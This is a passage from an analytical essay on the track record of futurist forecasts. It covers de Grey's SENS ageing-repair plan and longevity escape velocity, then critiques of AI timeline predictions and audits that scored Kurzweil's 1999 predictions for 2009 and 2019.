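| Changes to DNA in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Remove every cell's ability to lengthen its telomeres, the caps on its chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
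| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put working copies of 13 mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Waste builds up inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste builds up between cells | Prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Chemical bonds between proteins stiffen tissues | Drugs that break the bonds |

These proposals were at very different stages. Other researchers were already working on stem cells, and at least one drug for breaking the bonds had reached clinical trials. The cancer proposal was far more drastic. Cells in the blood, skin and gut divide constantly and would wear out if they could not lengthen their telomeres, so doctors would have to keep replacing the stem cells that produce them. Kurzweil, by contrast, wanted to lengthen the telomeres of cells grown in a dish before injecting them into patients.

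### One patient, aged 60

De Grey expected the first repairs to be incomplete. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), an excerpt from his book *Ending Aging*, he imagined doctors first treating a 60-year-old woman in 2031, when she would otherwise have 30 years left. The treatment removes the "easy" damage and leaves the "difficult" damage, which makes her biologically about 40. By 2051 she is 80 and biologically 60 again, but with 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 years' worth of difficult damage.

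His figures fit a simple model in which easy damage accounts for one-third of biological age and difficult damage for two-thirds:

biological age = ⅓ × (years of easy damage) + ⅔ × (years of difficult damage)

At 60 she has 60 years' worth of each kind of damage. Removing the easy damage lowers her biological age to ⅔ × 60 = 40. By 2051 it is ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 80 = 60, as de Grey said. If doctors only repeat the 2031 treatment, it falls to ⅔ × 80, or about 53, so she gains about 7 years instead of 20. De Grey guessed she would gain ten. The next treatment gains her about 2 years. The gains add up to 20 + 6.7 + 2.2 + ..., which never exceeds 30, so however often she repeated the original treatment, it could not keep her biological age at or below 60 once she had passed 90.

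She can escape only if the treatments improve while she waits. Suppose that each visit has to bring her back to a biological age of 40:

| Year | Her age | Biological age before and after | Share of damage that doctors must be able to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 60 | 60, then 40 | 33% |
| 2051 | 80 | 60, then 40 | 50% |
| 2071 | 100 | 60, then 40 | 60% |
| 2091 | 120 | 60, then 40 | 67% |

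The share of damage that doctors must be able to repair keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Between 2031 and 2051, the share they cannot repair has to fall from 67% to 50%, a rate that would halve it in 48 years. Between 2051 and 2071, it has to fall only fast enough to halve in 62 years. In their own calculations, de Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix similarly found that the irreparable damage had to halve about every 40 years at first and more slowly after that.

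This is why de Grey thought escape velocity was plausible for people but not for mice. If scientists rejuvenated two-year-old mice in 2016 and tripled the one year they had left, the mice would need better treatments by 2018. Two years is too short for much progress, so the mice would die in 2019 or 2020, whereas researchers would have 20 years to improve the treatments for the human patient.

De Grey expected many people alive in 2007 to reach 1,000. He got that figure from the death rate of young adults in rich countries, which is below 1 in 1,000 a year. People would still die from accidents and infections. If someone's risk stayed at exactly 1 in 1,000 a year, she would live another 1,000 years on average, although she would have an even chance of dying within about 690.

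### What the argument leaves open

The calculation assumes that a first treatment adds 20 or 30 years of life and that progress then continues. De Grey defended both assumptions with the history of flight. People failed to fly for centuries, but Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the first jet airliner flew 22 years after that, and the supersonic Concorde flew 20 years later. He concluded that it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come, but much easier to predict the improvements that follow.

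That undermines his own date, because the first treatment is the breakthrough. He accepted that history offers no accurate way to estimate how far off a breakthrough is, but thought experts had a duty to give estimates anyway and make their uncertainty clear.

Flight is also a poor example of steady improvement, because Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no faster airliner replaced it. De Grey made much the same point about the singularity in a 2006 talk, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007). He asked where the flying cars were and answered that people could not be bothered to build them. He could reply that people care more about staying alive than about crossing the Atlantic faster. That is a good reason to expect continued spending, but spending does not guarantee success against the damage that is harder to repair.

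Averages can also mislead here, because a patient could die of the remaining damage even if the share repaired kept to the schedule in the table. In the same talk de Grey said that we are "only as strong as our weakest link". A patient whose arteries, muscles and immune system are biologically 40 will still die if one vital organ fails. The brain may be the hardest organ to repair, since replacing old neurons could also remove the memories they help to store.

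### De Grey's dates and conditions

In his 2005 conference paper, de Grey gave a 50/50 chance of creating the first treatments within about 25 years (by about 2030), if the laboratory work "becomes well funded soon". At the Singularity Summit in 2006, he gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity within 25 or 30 years (between 2031 and 2036), provided there was good funding over the next ten years to prove the concept. He said it could easily take 100 years if researchers met new obstacles.

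De Grey expected success in mice first. He thought that with enough money, scientists might rejuvenate mice within a decade, and treatments for people might follow a decade or two later. He also thought that once the public saw old mice made young, it would demand the same for people, and funding would stop being a problem.

De Grey's 50% chance for a seven-part plan implies high confidence in each part. If all seven repairs had to work and were independent, each would need about a 90% chance, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all seven working would be under 1%. The repairs are not really independent, because several need better gene therapy and would succeed or fail together. A first treatment might also work without one of them. Even so, someone who doubts two or three of the repairs should put the overall chance well below 50%.

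### The biogerontologists' statement

According to de Grey, biogerontologists, who study the biology of ageing, said they were working to postpone it by a decade or two at most. He accused them of timidity. In July 2005 he argued in *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* that open discussion would attract public interest and increase funding for the field.

Twenty-eight of them answered in the same journal, *EMBO Reports*, that November. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, Warner, Anderson and colleagues (2005) dismissed the plan as scientifically unrealistic. The lead author, Huber Warner, had run the ageing biology programme at the US National Institute on Aging. The group objected that nobody had shown that any of the seven repairs, used alone, lengthened any organism's life. They accused de Grey of treating unsupported proposals as scientific ideas. They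 also warned of side effects from removing the enzyme that lengthens telomeres, and said he had overlooked the ageing of the immune system. According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they thought he was seriously harming their field.

De Grey (2005) replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*. He compared them to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. His main argument was that medicine is engineering, and engineers combine parts that do nothing useful alone. His example was that Henry Ford did not have to warn customers that a car's separate parts stay still when someone pours burning petrol on them.

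The car analogy is a valid reply to the objection about lifespan, because if seven kinds of damage can each kill, repairing one may add little to an animal's life even when the repair works perfectly. But Ford could measure an engine's power on a bench before he had a car to put it in. De Grey's critics could fairly ask for the same kind of evidence, such as a treated mouse with fewer mitochondrial mutations or less waste in its cells, but for several of the repairs nobody had a working version to test.

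De Grey replied to the detailed criticisms by saying that his critics had not read enough of his work. He counted the ageing of the immune system under the loss of cells and the build-up of senescent ones, and he had already written about the side effects of removing the telomere enzyme. He also claimed that equally eminent scientists had declined to sign the statement. He called the suggestion that he apply for public grants empty, because grants depend on mainstream scientists believing that a project is likely to work. That makes unconventional research difficult to fund, but every proposal has to meet the same test, including the many that deserve to be turned down.

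The quarrel soon became more polite. De Grey debated Warner at a meeting of the Gerontological Society of America, and by the end, according to Times Higher Education, Warner had invited him to write up his talk for publication. In 2006 Warner published a calmer critique, concluding that SENS was too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing. De Grey replied in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006), praising the critique's tone but rejecting its conclusion.

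By then they disagreed partly about values. Someone who gives SENS a 5% chance of success could still support spending a modest sum on it, because ageing kills so many people. But a chance that low would rule out a 50% forecast for the 2030s, even if the research were worth funding.

### The Technology Review challenge

In July 2005, according to Live Science, de Grey and the magazine *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that the SENS plan was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation each put up half the money.

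Five teams entered and three met the terms. The judges were Rodney Brooks of MIT, the geneticist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and two company founders with scientific backgrounds, Anita Goel and Vikram Kumar. The magazine reported in July 2006 that no entry had met the standard, in an article reposted by the blogger crabsallover (2010) in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* The judges thought the best entry was by Preston Estep and his colleagues, who received the magazine's $10,000 and gave it to a charity for research on ageing.

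Myhrvold, writing for the panel, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He said he would be surprised if de Grey was right about most of his claims. Venter thought the challengers had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it. Most of the judges criticised Estep's team for failing to consider SENS as an engineering project.

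The team rejected the verdict. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) complained that none of the judges was an expert on ageing and that they had ignored the evidence that de Grey misrepresented other people's research. His clearest example was de Grey's claim that changes to nuclear DNA matter only because they cause cancer, and that other changes accumulate too slowly to harm anyone at the ages people now reach.

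The example came from a study of female mice. Their cells shut down one of their two X chromosomes, but some of its genes switch back on with age. De Grey said the data suggested that this reactivation slowed in older mice, which would support his claim. Estep replied that the study's graphs showed it levelling off only in mice with a genetic abnormality, while in normal mice it kept increasing at every age.

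That would weaken the claim that seven kinds of damage are the complete list, but it would not refute SENS, because it would not prove that these changes harm normal mice. The whole argument depends on the list being complete, because an eighth kind that nobody was repairing could kill the patient.

De Grey won the challenge, but the rules made it easy for him to win. The verdict does not support his critics' charge of pseudoscience, but it does not support his dates either, because an idea can deserve debate and still have a very small chance of working.

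The plan has since gained some standing. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats it as one of two prominent frameworks for research on ageing. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, described SENS as "highly controversial" but considered treatments that target senescent cells among the most promising in the field. De Grey had been proposing to kill those cells since 2002.

### How the dates moved

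Kurzweil repeatedly forecast that in about 15 years, adult life expectancy would be growing by more than a year annually. In December 2007 the financial writer Tobias (2007), in *Oh, Boy*, repeated the forecast from an interview Kurzweil gave to C-SPAN in 2006. Patterson (2008), in *A vision of the future with Ray Kurzweil*, quoted Kurzweil saying "within 15 years" and attributing the figure to "our models". In April 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he expected it in another 15 years, in a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*. A reader of the site, which supports research into rejuvenation, complained that the date was always 15 years away.

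| Forecaster | When said | Forecast of longevity escape velocity | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2006, as relayed by Tobias | In about 15 years | About 2021 |
| Kurzweil | July 2007 | In under 15 years | Before mid-2022 |
| Kurzweil | 2008 | Within 15 years | By 2023 |
| Kurzweil | April 2013 | In another 15 years | About 2028 |
| Kurzweil | 2025 | In about 7 years | About 2032 |
| de Grey | 2006 | 50% within 25 or 30 years, with good funding | 2031 to 2036 |
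| de Grey | February 2018 | 50% within 20 years | 2038 |
| de Grey | 2021 | 50% by 2036 | 2036 |

Kurzweil's first three dates have passed, and those forecasts were wrong because life expectancy was not growing by anything close to a year per year. In the United States it was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2007. Between 2006 and 2013 he postponed the date by seven years. Over the next twelve years he postponed it by only four more, so he made his latest forecast, which is still open, much closer to its deadline than the earlier ones.

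He has also given figures that allow a check on the latest date. In 2025 he said that medical progress was giving people back about four months for every year they lived, and that by about 2032 it would give back the full twelve. If the gain grows by the same percentage g each year, then

4 × (1 + g)⁷ = 12, so g = 3^(1/7) − 1, or about 17% a year

| Year | Months regained |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 |
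| 2026 | 4.7 |
| 2027 | 5.5 |
| 2028 | 6.4 |
| 2029 | 7.5 |
| 2030 | 8.8 |
| 2031 | 10.3 |
| 2032 | 12.0 |

On this path, medicine would add about four years to people's remaining life expectancy over the seven years from 2025 to 2031. Someone with 20 years left at the start of 2025 would have about 17 left at the start of 2032, and the number would stop falling from then on.

Growth of 17% a year means doubling every 4.4 years. If the annual gain in life expectancy doubled every year, as Kurzweil said information technologies do, it would pass twelve months in 2027. His date of 2032 therefore assumes that the gain grows much more slowly than the technology that is supposed to produce it.

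Even growth of 17% a year would be a sharp break with the past. In his 2007 talk, according to Cannon, Kurzweil gave average life expectancy as 37 years in 1800, 48 in 1900 and 78 at the time. Those figures imply average gains of 1.3 months a year in the nineteenth century and 3.4 months a year after 1900. If the gain rose from 3.4 months in 2007 to 4 months in 2025, it would have grown by about 1% a year, and at that pace it would not reach twelve months until about 2135. The comparison is rough because much of the earlier gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, which doesn't lengthen the lives of people who are already adults. But the past figures give no reason to expect growth to speed up as much within seven years as Kurzweil's forecast requires.

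De Grey's date has moved much less. His 2018 forecast comes from Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on Progress and Timescales in Rejuvenation Research*, an interview in which he also gave a 10% chance that escape velocity would take over 100 years. If the chance of reaching it were the same every year and added up to 50% over 20 years, the chance of it taking over 100 years would be only about 3%. De Grey was leaving room for the unknown obstacles he had mentioned in 2006.

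In 2018 he gave even odds of a decisive success in mice within five years, and said it could take 10 or 15 if researchers were unlucky. It had not happened by early 2023. One miss at even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster, but this miss matters because he expected success in mice to bring in the money for all the later steps.

The money had not come before then either. De Grey's foundation was spending about $5 million a year in 2018, and he said $50 million a year would make the work about three times faster. According to Fight Aging!, the best possible schedule, ten years for mice and ten more for people, needed at least $100 million a year. By that standard, nobody met the funding condition he had set in 2006, so his original forecast would not count as wrong even if 2036 passed without success.

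The funding shortfall makes de Grey's later dates harder to explain. If good funding from 2006 would have given even odds by 2031 to 2036, a decade without it should have pushed the date back by several years at least. The 2018 forecast did move to 2038, but the 2021 forecast returned to 2036, the end of the original range. De Grey reported laboratory progress in 2018, saying that his foundation had revived work on two of the hardest repairs, the mitochondrial genes and the bonds that stiffen tissue, after 15 to 20 years without progress. He hoped to start human trials of the most difficult treatments in the early 2020s.

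## The sceptics' case and the forecasters' past record

Between about 2006 and 2011, the forecasters' many critics argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to predict when it would be built, that similar forecasts had failed before, and that the dates seemed to reflect what the forecasters wanted. Researchers have since tested parts of this case on collections of old predictions, and volunteers have graded the accuracy of 277 predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999 about 2009 and 2019.

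### No theory to date from

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published an issue on the singularity and asked scientists and technologists for their opinions. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it will come, citing the domed cities and jet-pack commuting people imagined when he was a child. He also rejected arguments from the growth of computing: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that "life and intelligence are far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe".

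In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He explained that neuroscientists can record the electrical pulses of brain cells but do not know the "neural code", the rules by which those pulses represent a face, a word or a memory. Someone who recorded every pulse inside a laptop would have similar trouble working out what program it was running. Kurzweil's ever-better scanners might therefore give researchers more recordings without helping them understand what the pulses represent, which is close to McDermott's point about scanned brains.

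Rodney Brooks was a milder sceptic. He thought that people are machines and saw no reason in principle why other machines could not be intelligent, but he expected gradual change. His talk at the 2007 summit was titled "The Singularity: A Period, Not an Event". In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, he had asked why robots and simulated creatures still seemed so much less alive than animals. He suggested that researchers might have a few settings wrong, too little computing power, or models that were too simple. They might also be missing an idea that nobody had yet imagined, and nobody can predict from hardware trends when such an idea will come.

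In a September 2008 blog post called "The Singularity Is Far", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but he thought such outcomes "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". He also doubted that progress was speeding up in general, since it seemed to have slowed in transport and energy.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made the argument more exact by distinguishing projects that need mainly hard work, which they called grind, from those that need insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take fairly well because they have seen similar work before. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because the proof needs a new idea. General AI may be even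 harder to date because it is a less clearly stated problem. A forecaster who uses Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive is treating it as grind, and so has to show that it needs no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out that step.

This is a strong argument against a narrow date, including 2029, but it gives little support to a late one. Someone who does not know which insights are missing has no basis for saying they will take centuries, so this ignorance should widen the range of dates in both directions. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Pinker's remark is also somewhat less convincing now, because processing power solved more problems than he expected, though not all of them. AI companies later improved their systems greatly by training similar networks with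 far more computing power and data.

### Forecasts that had already failed

Critics could point to half a century of forecasts that had missed their dates. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of judges into thinking it was human in a short conversation. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstract concepts and self-improvement.

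In 1958, seven years before Simon forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years, he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996. If that theorem counts as important, Simon was right about what machines would do, but both results took nearly four times as long as he allowed.

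In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ early, in about 2002, but no machine with human intelligence had appeared by 2010. His hardware forecast was good enough, but he was wrong to expect intelligence to follow soon after the hardware, and Kurzweil's argument depends on the same assumption.

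These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Until general AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will be wrong, so we would see the same record whether general AI was impossible or only later than people thought. The record is good evidence that experts have been overconfident, and a reason to distrust narrow ranges, but we cannot use it to determine which later date is right.

It is also hard to tell in advance which forecasters to believe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its day, but it was wildly wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, argued that AI researchers would struggle with problems such as ambiguity. Computer scientists had good reasons to dismiss him, but he turned out to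 be right about much of it.

### The sceptics' own dates

Dreyfus went further than his evidence allowed. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that researchers should in the long run think about non-digital machines. Digital computers later beat the best human chess players and produced usable translations. Hofstadter made a similar mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat every human player at chess, and that it might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. But Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

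| Sceptic | When | Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers may be near their limits | Wrong |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | No program without general intelligence will beat everyone at chess | Wrong |
| Pinker | 2008 | No singularity, ever | Open |
| Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named | 2008 | No singularity, ever | Open |
| Hofstadter | 2008 | Doubtful within the next couple of centuries | Open, but he has since given it up |
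| Brooks | 2018 | Even odds of general AI by 2200 | Open |

A forecast of "never" is easy to defend because no date can confirm it, although an event could refute it at any time. Brooks and Hofstadter named periods that end long after their own deaths. Critics complained that AI forecasters chose dates late enough not to embarrass them during their careers, but these sceptics took even less risk. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took more risk by betting against Kurzweil's 2029 forecast.

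Some of the sceptics have since changed their minds. In a 2023 podcast, Hofstadter said that he had once thought machines would need hundreds of years to rival people, and that recent progress had shaken some of his core beliefs. Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety. These changes of mind do not establish when general AI will come, but both men had publicly argued for long timescales, so they had no obvious motive to shorten them.

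### Whether the dates were wishes

Hofstadter told *American Scientist* in 2007 that Kurzweil was terrified by his own mortality and longed to avoid death. In an essay the same year, Kelly turned that kind of suspicion into a general rule. He called it the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology are dated just inside the forecaster's lifetime. In 1993 Maes had listed colleagues who publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's predicted date was close to the year they would turn 70.

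Her list was small and informal. Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. It contained 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. If the law were true, the predicted years should cluster around the expected years of death, but only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of them.

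The law also implies that older forecasters should predict much shorter waits, with a 60-year-old expecting AI about 30 years sooner than a 30-year-old does. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of −0.017, almost exactly zero, between age and predicted wait in a version of the same collection.

Together, the two tests make it unlikely that the law describes forecasters in general, but it may still describe particular people. Kurzweil's date fits the law closely, because he will turn 81 in 2029, and an American man of 57, his age in 2005, could expect to live to about 80. But Goertzel turned 50 in 2016 and Yudkowsky turned 31 in 2010, so neither needed his date to be right to live to see general AI. Vinge, who would have been 86 at the end of 2030, died in 2024.

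Even in Kurzweil's case the fit proves little, because he published the calculation behind his date. His wishes could still have influenced that calculation, especially the decade he allowed for software. Readers therefore have a reason to check that step with extra care, but to reject it they would need to find a fault in the argument itself.

### Always about twenty years away

The old joke that AI is always about twenty years away has more support. Of the 95 predictions in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that this distance lets a forecaster claim that his work will soon matter, with little risk of being proved wrong before he retires. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern, so the newer ones may contain the same errors.

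Still, a forecast that stays the same number of years away is not always a mistake. An atom of radioactive promethium-145 has on average about 25 years left before it decays, however long it has already existed. If general AI depended on an insight that was equally likely to come in any year, a sensible forecaster would give the same average wait in 2010 as in 1980, but would also have to give a very wide range. With an average wait of 25 years, there is a 5% chance that the insight comes within about 15 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 75 years.

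The best-known result of the 2012 paper, repeated by Armstrong and colleagues in 2014, was that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, but it rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how the forecaster had arrived at the date, with "expert authority" as a possible answer. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the 62 entries with that answer for the experts and the other 33 for everyone else. Kurzweil, Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

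Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. In those data, researchers on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. That agrees with the polls in which people at conferences on general AI gave earlier dates than the most-cited AI authors did.

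A difference between groups does not show which group is right. The spread of the predicted dates is stronger evidence against the experts, and the spreadsheet error does not affect it. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so most of the predictions must be badly wrong whenever general AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect such errors, which is that people become good at a kind of judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts when general AI will arrive may wait decades to find out.

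### Kurzweil marks himself

Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts make a better test, because their dates have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 had failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) printed his ratings of the other six: three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, wrong.

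That October, Kurzweil reviewed the predictions one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The share he rated entirely or essentially correct had fallen from 94% to 86%, although both counts covered the same book. The longer list had 26 more predictions that he rated entirely correct, but also 14 more that he rated partially correct.

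Kurzweil complained that critics picked out a few failures and ignored his many successes, which was a fair objection to a list of seven. He also argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years, while his opponents thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. In a film he made, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote that in that case he would lose his bet, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

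That is reasonable for 2029. Four years is a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead, and anyone who had expected the event in 2200 would have been much further off. But it is a large error in one made ten years ahead. Kurzweil also said he began studying trends because most inventions fail because of bad timing. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a company that had launched a product in the 2000s for a world with self-driving cars and common speech translation would have been in trouble.

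The magazine's main complaint was that Kurzweil's predictions had loopholes. In 2005 he told an audience that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothes and surroundings, and that displays would write images directly onto the retina. Read literally, this was false. It was true only if it meant that smartphones and other small devices would do the work of computers, and that reading made it nearly useless to someone planning ahead, because people could already buy such devices in 2005.

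Kurzweil's reputation for foreseeing the internet has a similar weakness, because he was extending an existing trend rather than imagining something new. His forecast was still useful. In 1990 he correctly predicted that portable computers would connect wirelessly to international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages.

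### What outside assessors found

Armstrong organised an independent audit of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false, each in a random order. One volunteer marked all 172, and the nine made 531 judgements in total. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had probably chosen 2009 only as a round ten years ahead. Another group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, marked the predictions separately, with less careful controls. In 2020 Armstrong ran a similar audit of 105 statements about 2019, with 34 volunteers.

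| Who marked | Predictions for | Number of statements | True or mostly true | Partial or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

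The nine volunteers found slightly more failures than successes. The result depended little on the one who marked everything, since giving each volunteer equal weight changed the figures by only about one percentage point.

Whether 42% is good depends on how difficult the predictions were, because a forecaster can raise his score by sticking to safe ones. Nobody has worked out what a well-informed guesser would have scored in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues thought the score impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain.

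In 2022 a software engineer checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and counted only 7% as accurate. This does not contradict Armstrong's figure, because the list covers several of Kurzweil's books and the engineer marked strictly. The engineer's scores are more useful for comparing Kurzweil with other futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon got 10%, the highest of the futurists whose predictions the engineer could score. By that standard Kurzweil was about average for a profession that did badly. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting on cautious outcomes against people who made bold claims.

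In the audits, Kurzweil did worst at judging his own forecasts, giving himself about twice the score that the nine volunteers gave him. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he makes poor use of feedback, and that readers should trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement. They did not extend this trust to his wider law, which also covers biological evolution and the whole history of technology. They tested that law by imagining small changes to the past. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. Since a smooth curve leaves no room for such accidents, they thought the wider law was almost certainly wrong.

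Their trust in the computing trend needs qualifying too, because the price of computing later fell more slowly than Kurzweil's curve required.

### One prediction, several scores

Much of the disagreement comes from how people score the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. According to Kurzweil, the first such app, for Arabic, came out in June 2009, and a Spanish–English one followed in October. He described these apps as popular by December, though he conceded that one could argue about how "common" their use was.

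Suppose we separate what the phones could do from what people did with them, and mark both claims at three dates:

| | May 2009 | December 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones on sale can translate speech | False | True | True |
| People commonly use them to do so | False | False | Arguable |
| Score as one prediction that needs both parts | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 or 1 of 1 |
| Score as two predictions | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 or 2 of 2 |

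Judged on the facts of December 2009, Kurzweil could receive no credit, half credit or, if the test is only whether the technology existed, full credit. The weaker claim had come true seven months later, and the stronger one may have come true within ten years.

Splitting claims can also give credit for predictions that nobody would have doubted. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "intelligent" roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored 50% for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting can also lower a score if several statements depend on one false assumption, because each then counts as a separate failure. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that someone could turn a single forecast about Moore's law into many,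 about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which would mostly succeed or fail together. The 172 statements therefore provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would.

Judging a forecast depends just as much on the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct by counting the phone, camera and music player in someone's pockets, the computer and printer on the desk, and the separate processors inside each device. Most people would call a laptop with four processor cores one computer.

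Even with a numerical forecast, the size of the error depends on how one describes it. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. The fastest machine that November managed about 1.8 quadrillion, so his forecast was too high by a factor of 11. It was also about three years early, since IBM's Sequoia, designed for a peak of 20 quadrillion, started work in 2012. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, while Kurzweil described it as off by a few years.

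Armstrong had tested his method on ten random predictions and found five of them true to some extent. Another reader scored Kurzweil at 10% to 20% on the same ten, because he required every part of a prediction to be right. This strict approach suits someone who wants to rely on the predictions as a whole, since any part could be wrong. Partial credit is fairer for judging whether Kurzweil knew more than other people in 1999.

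### The predictions for 2019

In the 2020 audit, the volunteers marked 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10% (figures are rounded). They made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of the 34 volunteers marked every statement. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

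The volunteers were told to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. This affected Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote. Both were false in 2019 and true for a time in 2020, but only because governments had closed schools and offices. Video calls had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil's score fell from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty, although different volunteers marked the two lists. Some of his readers have suggested that he describes the future correctly but expects it too soon, and that most of the 2009 predictions had come true by 2019. If so, it matters how the delay grows. He may be ten years early whatever the distance, or things may take twice as long as he expects. Both rules move a prediction for 2009 to 2019, but they disagree about the later ones:

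| Kurzweil's date, given in 1999 | If he is always ten years early | If everything takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

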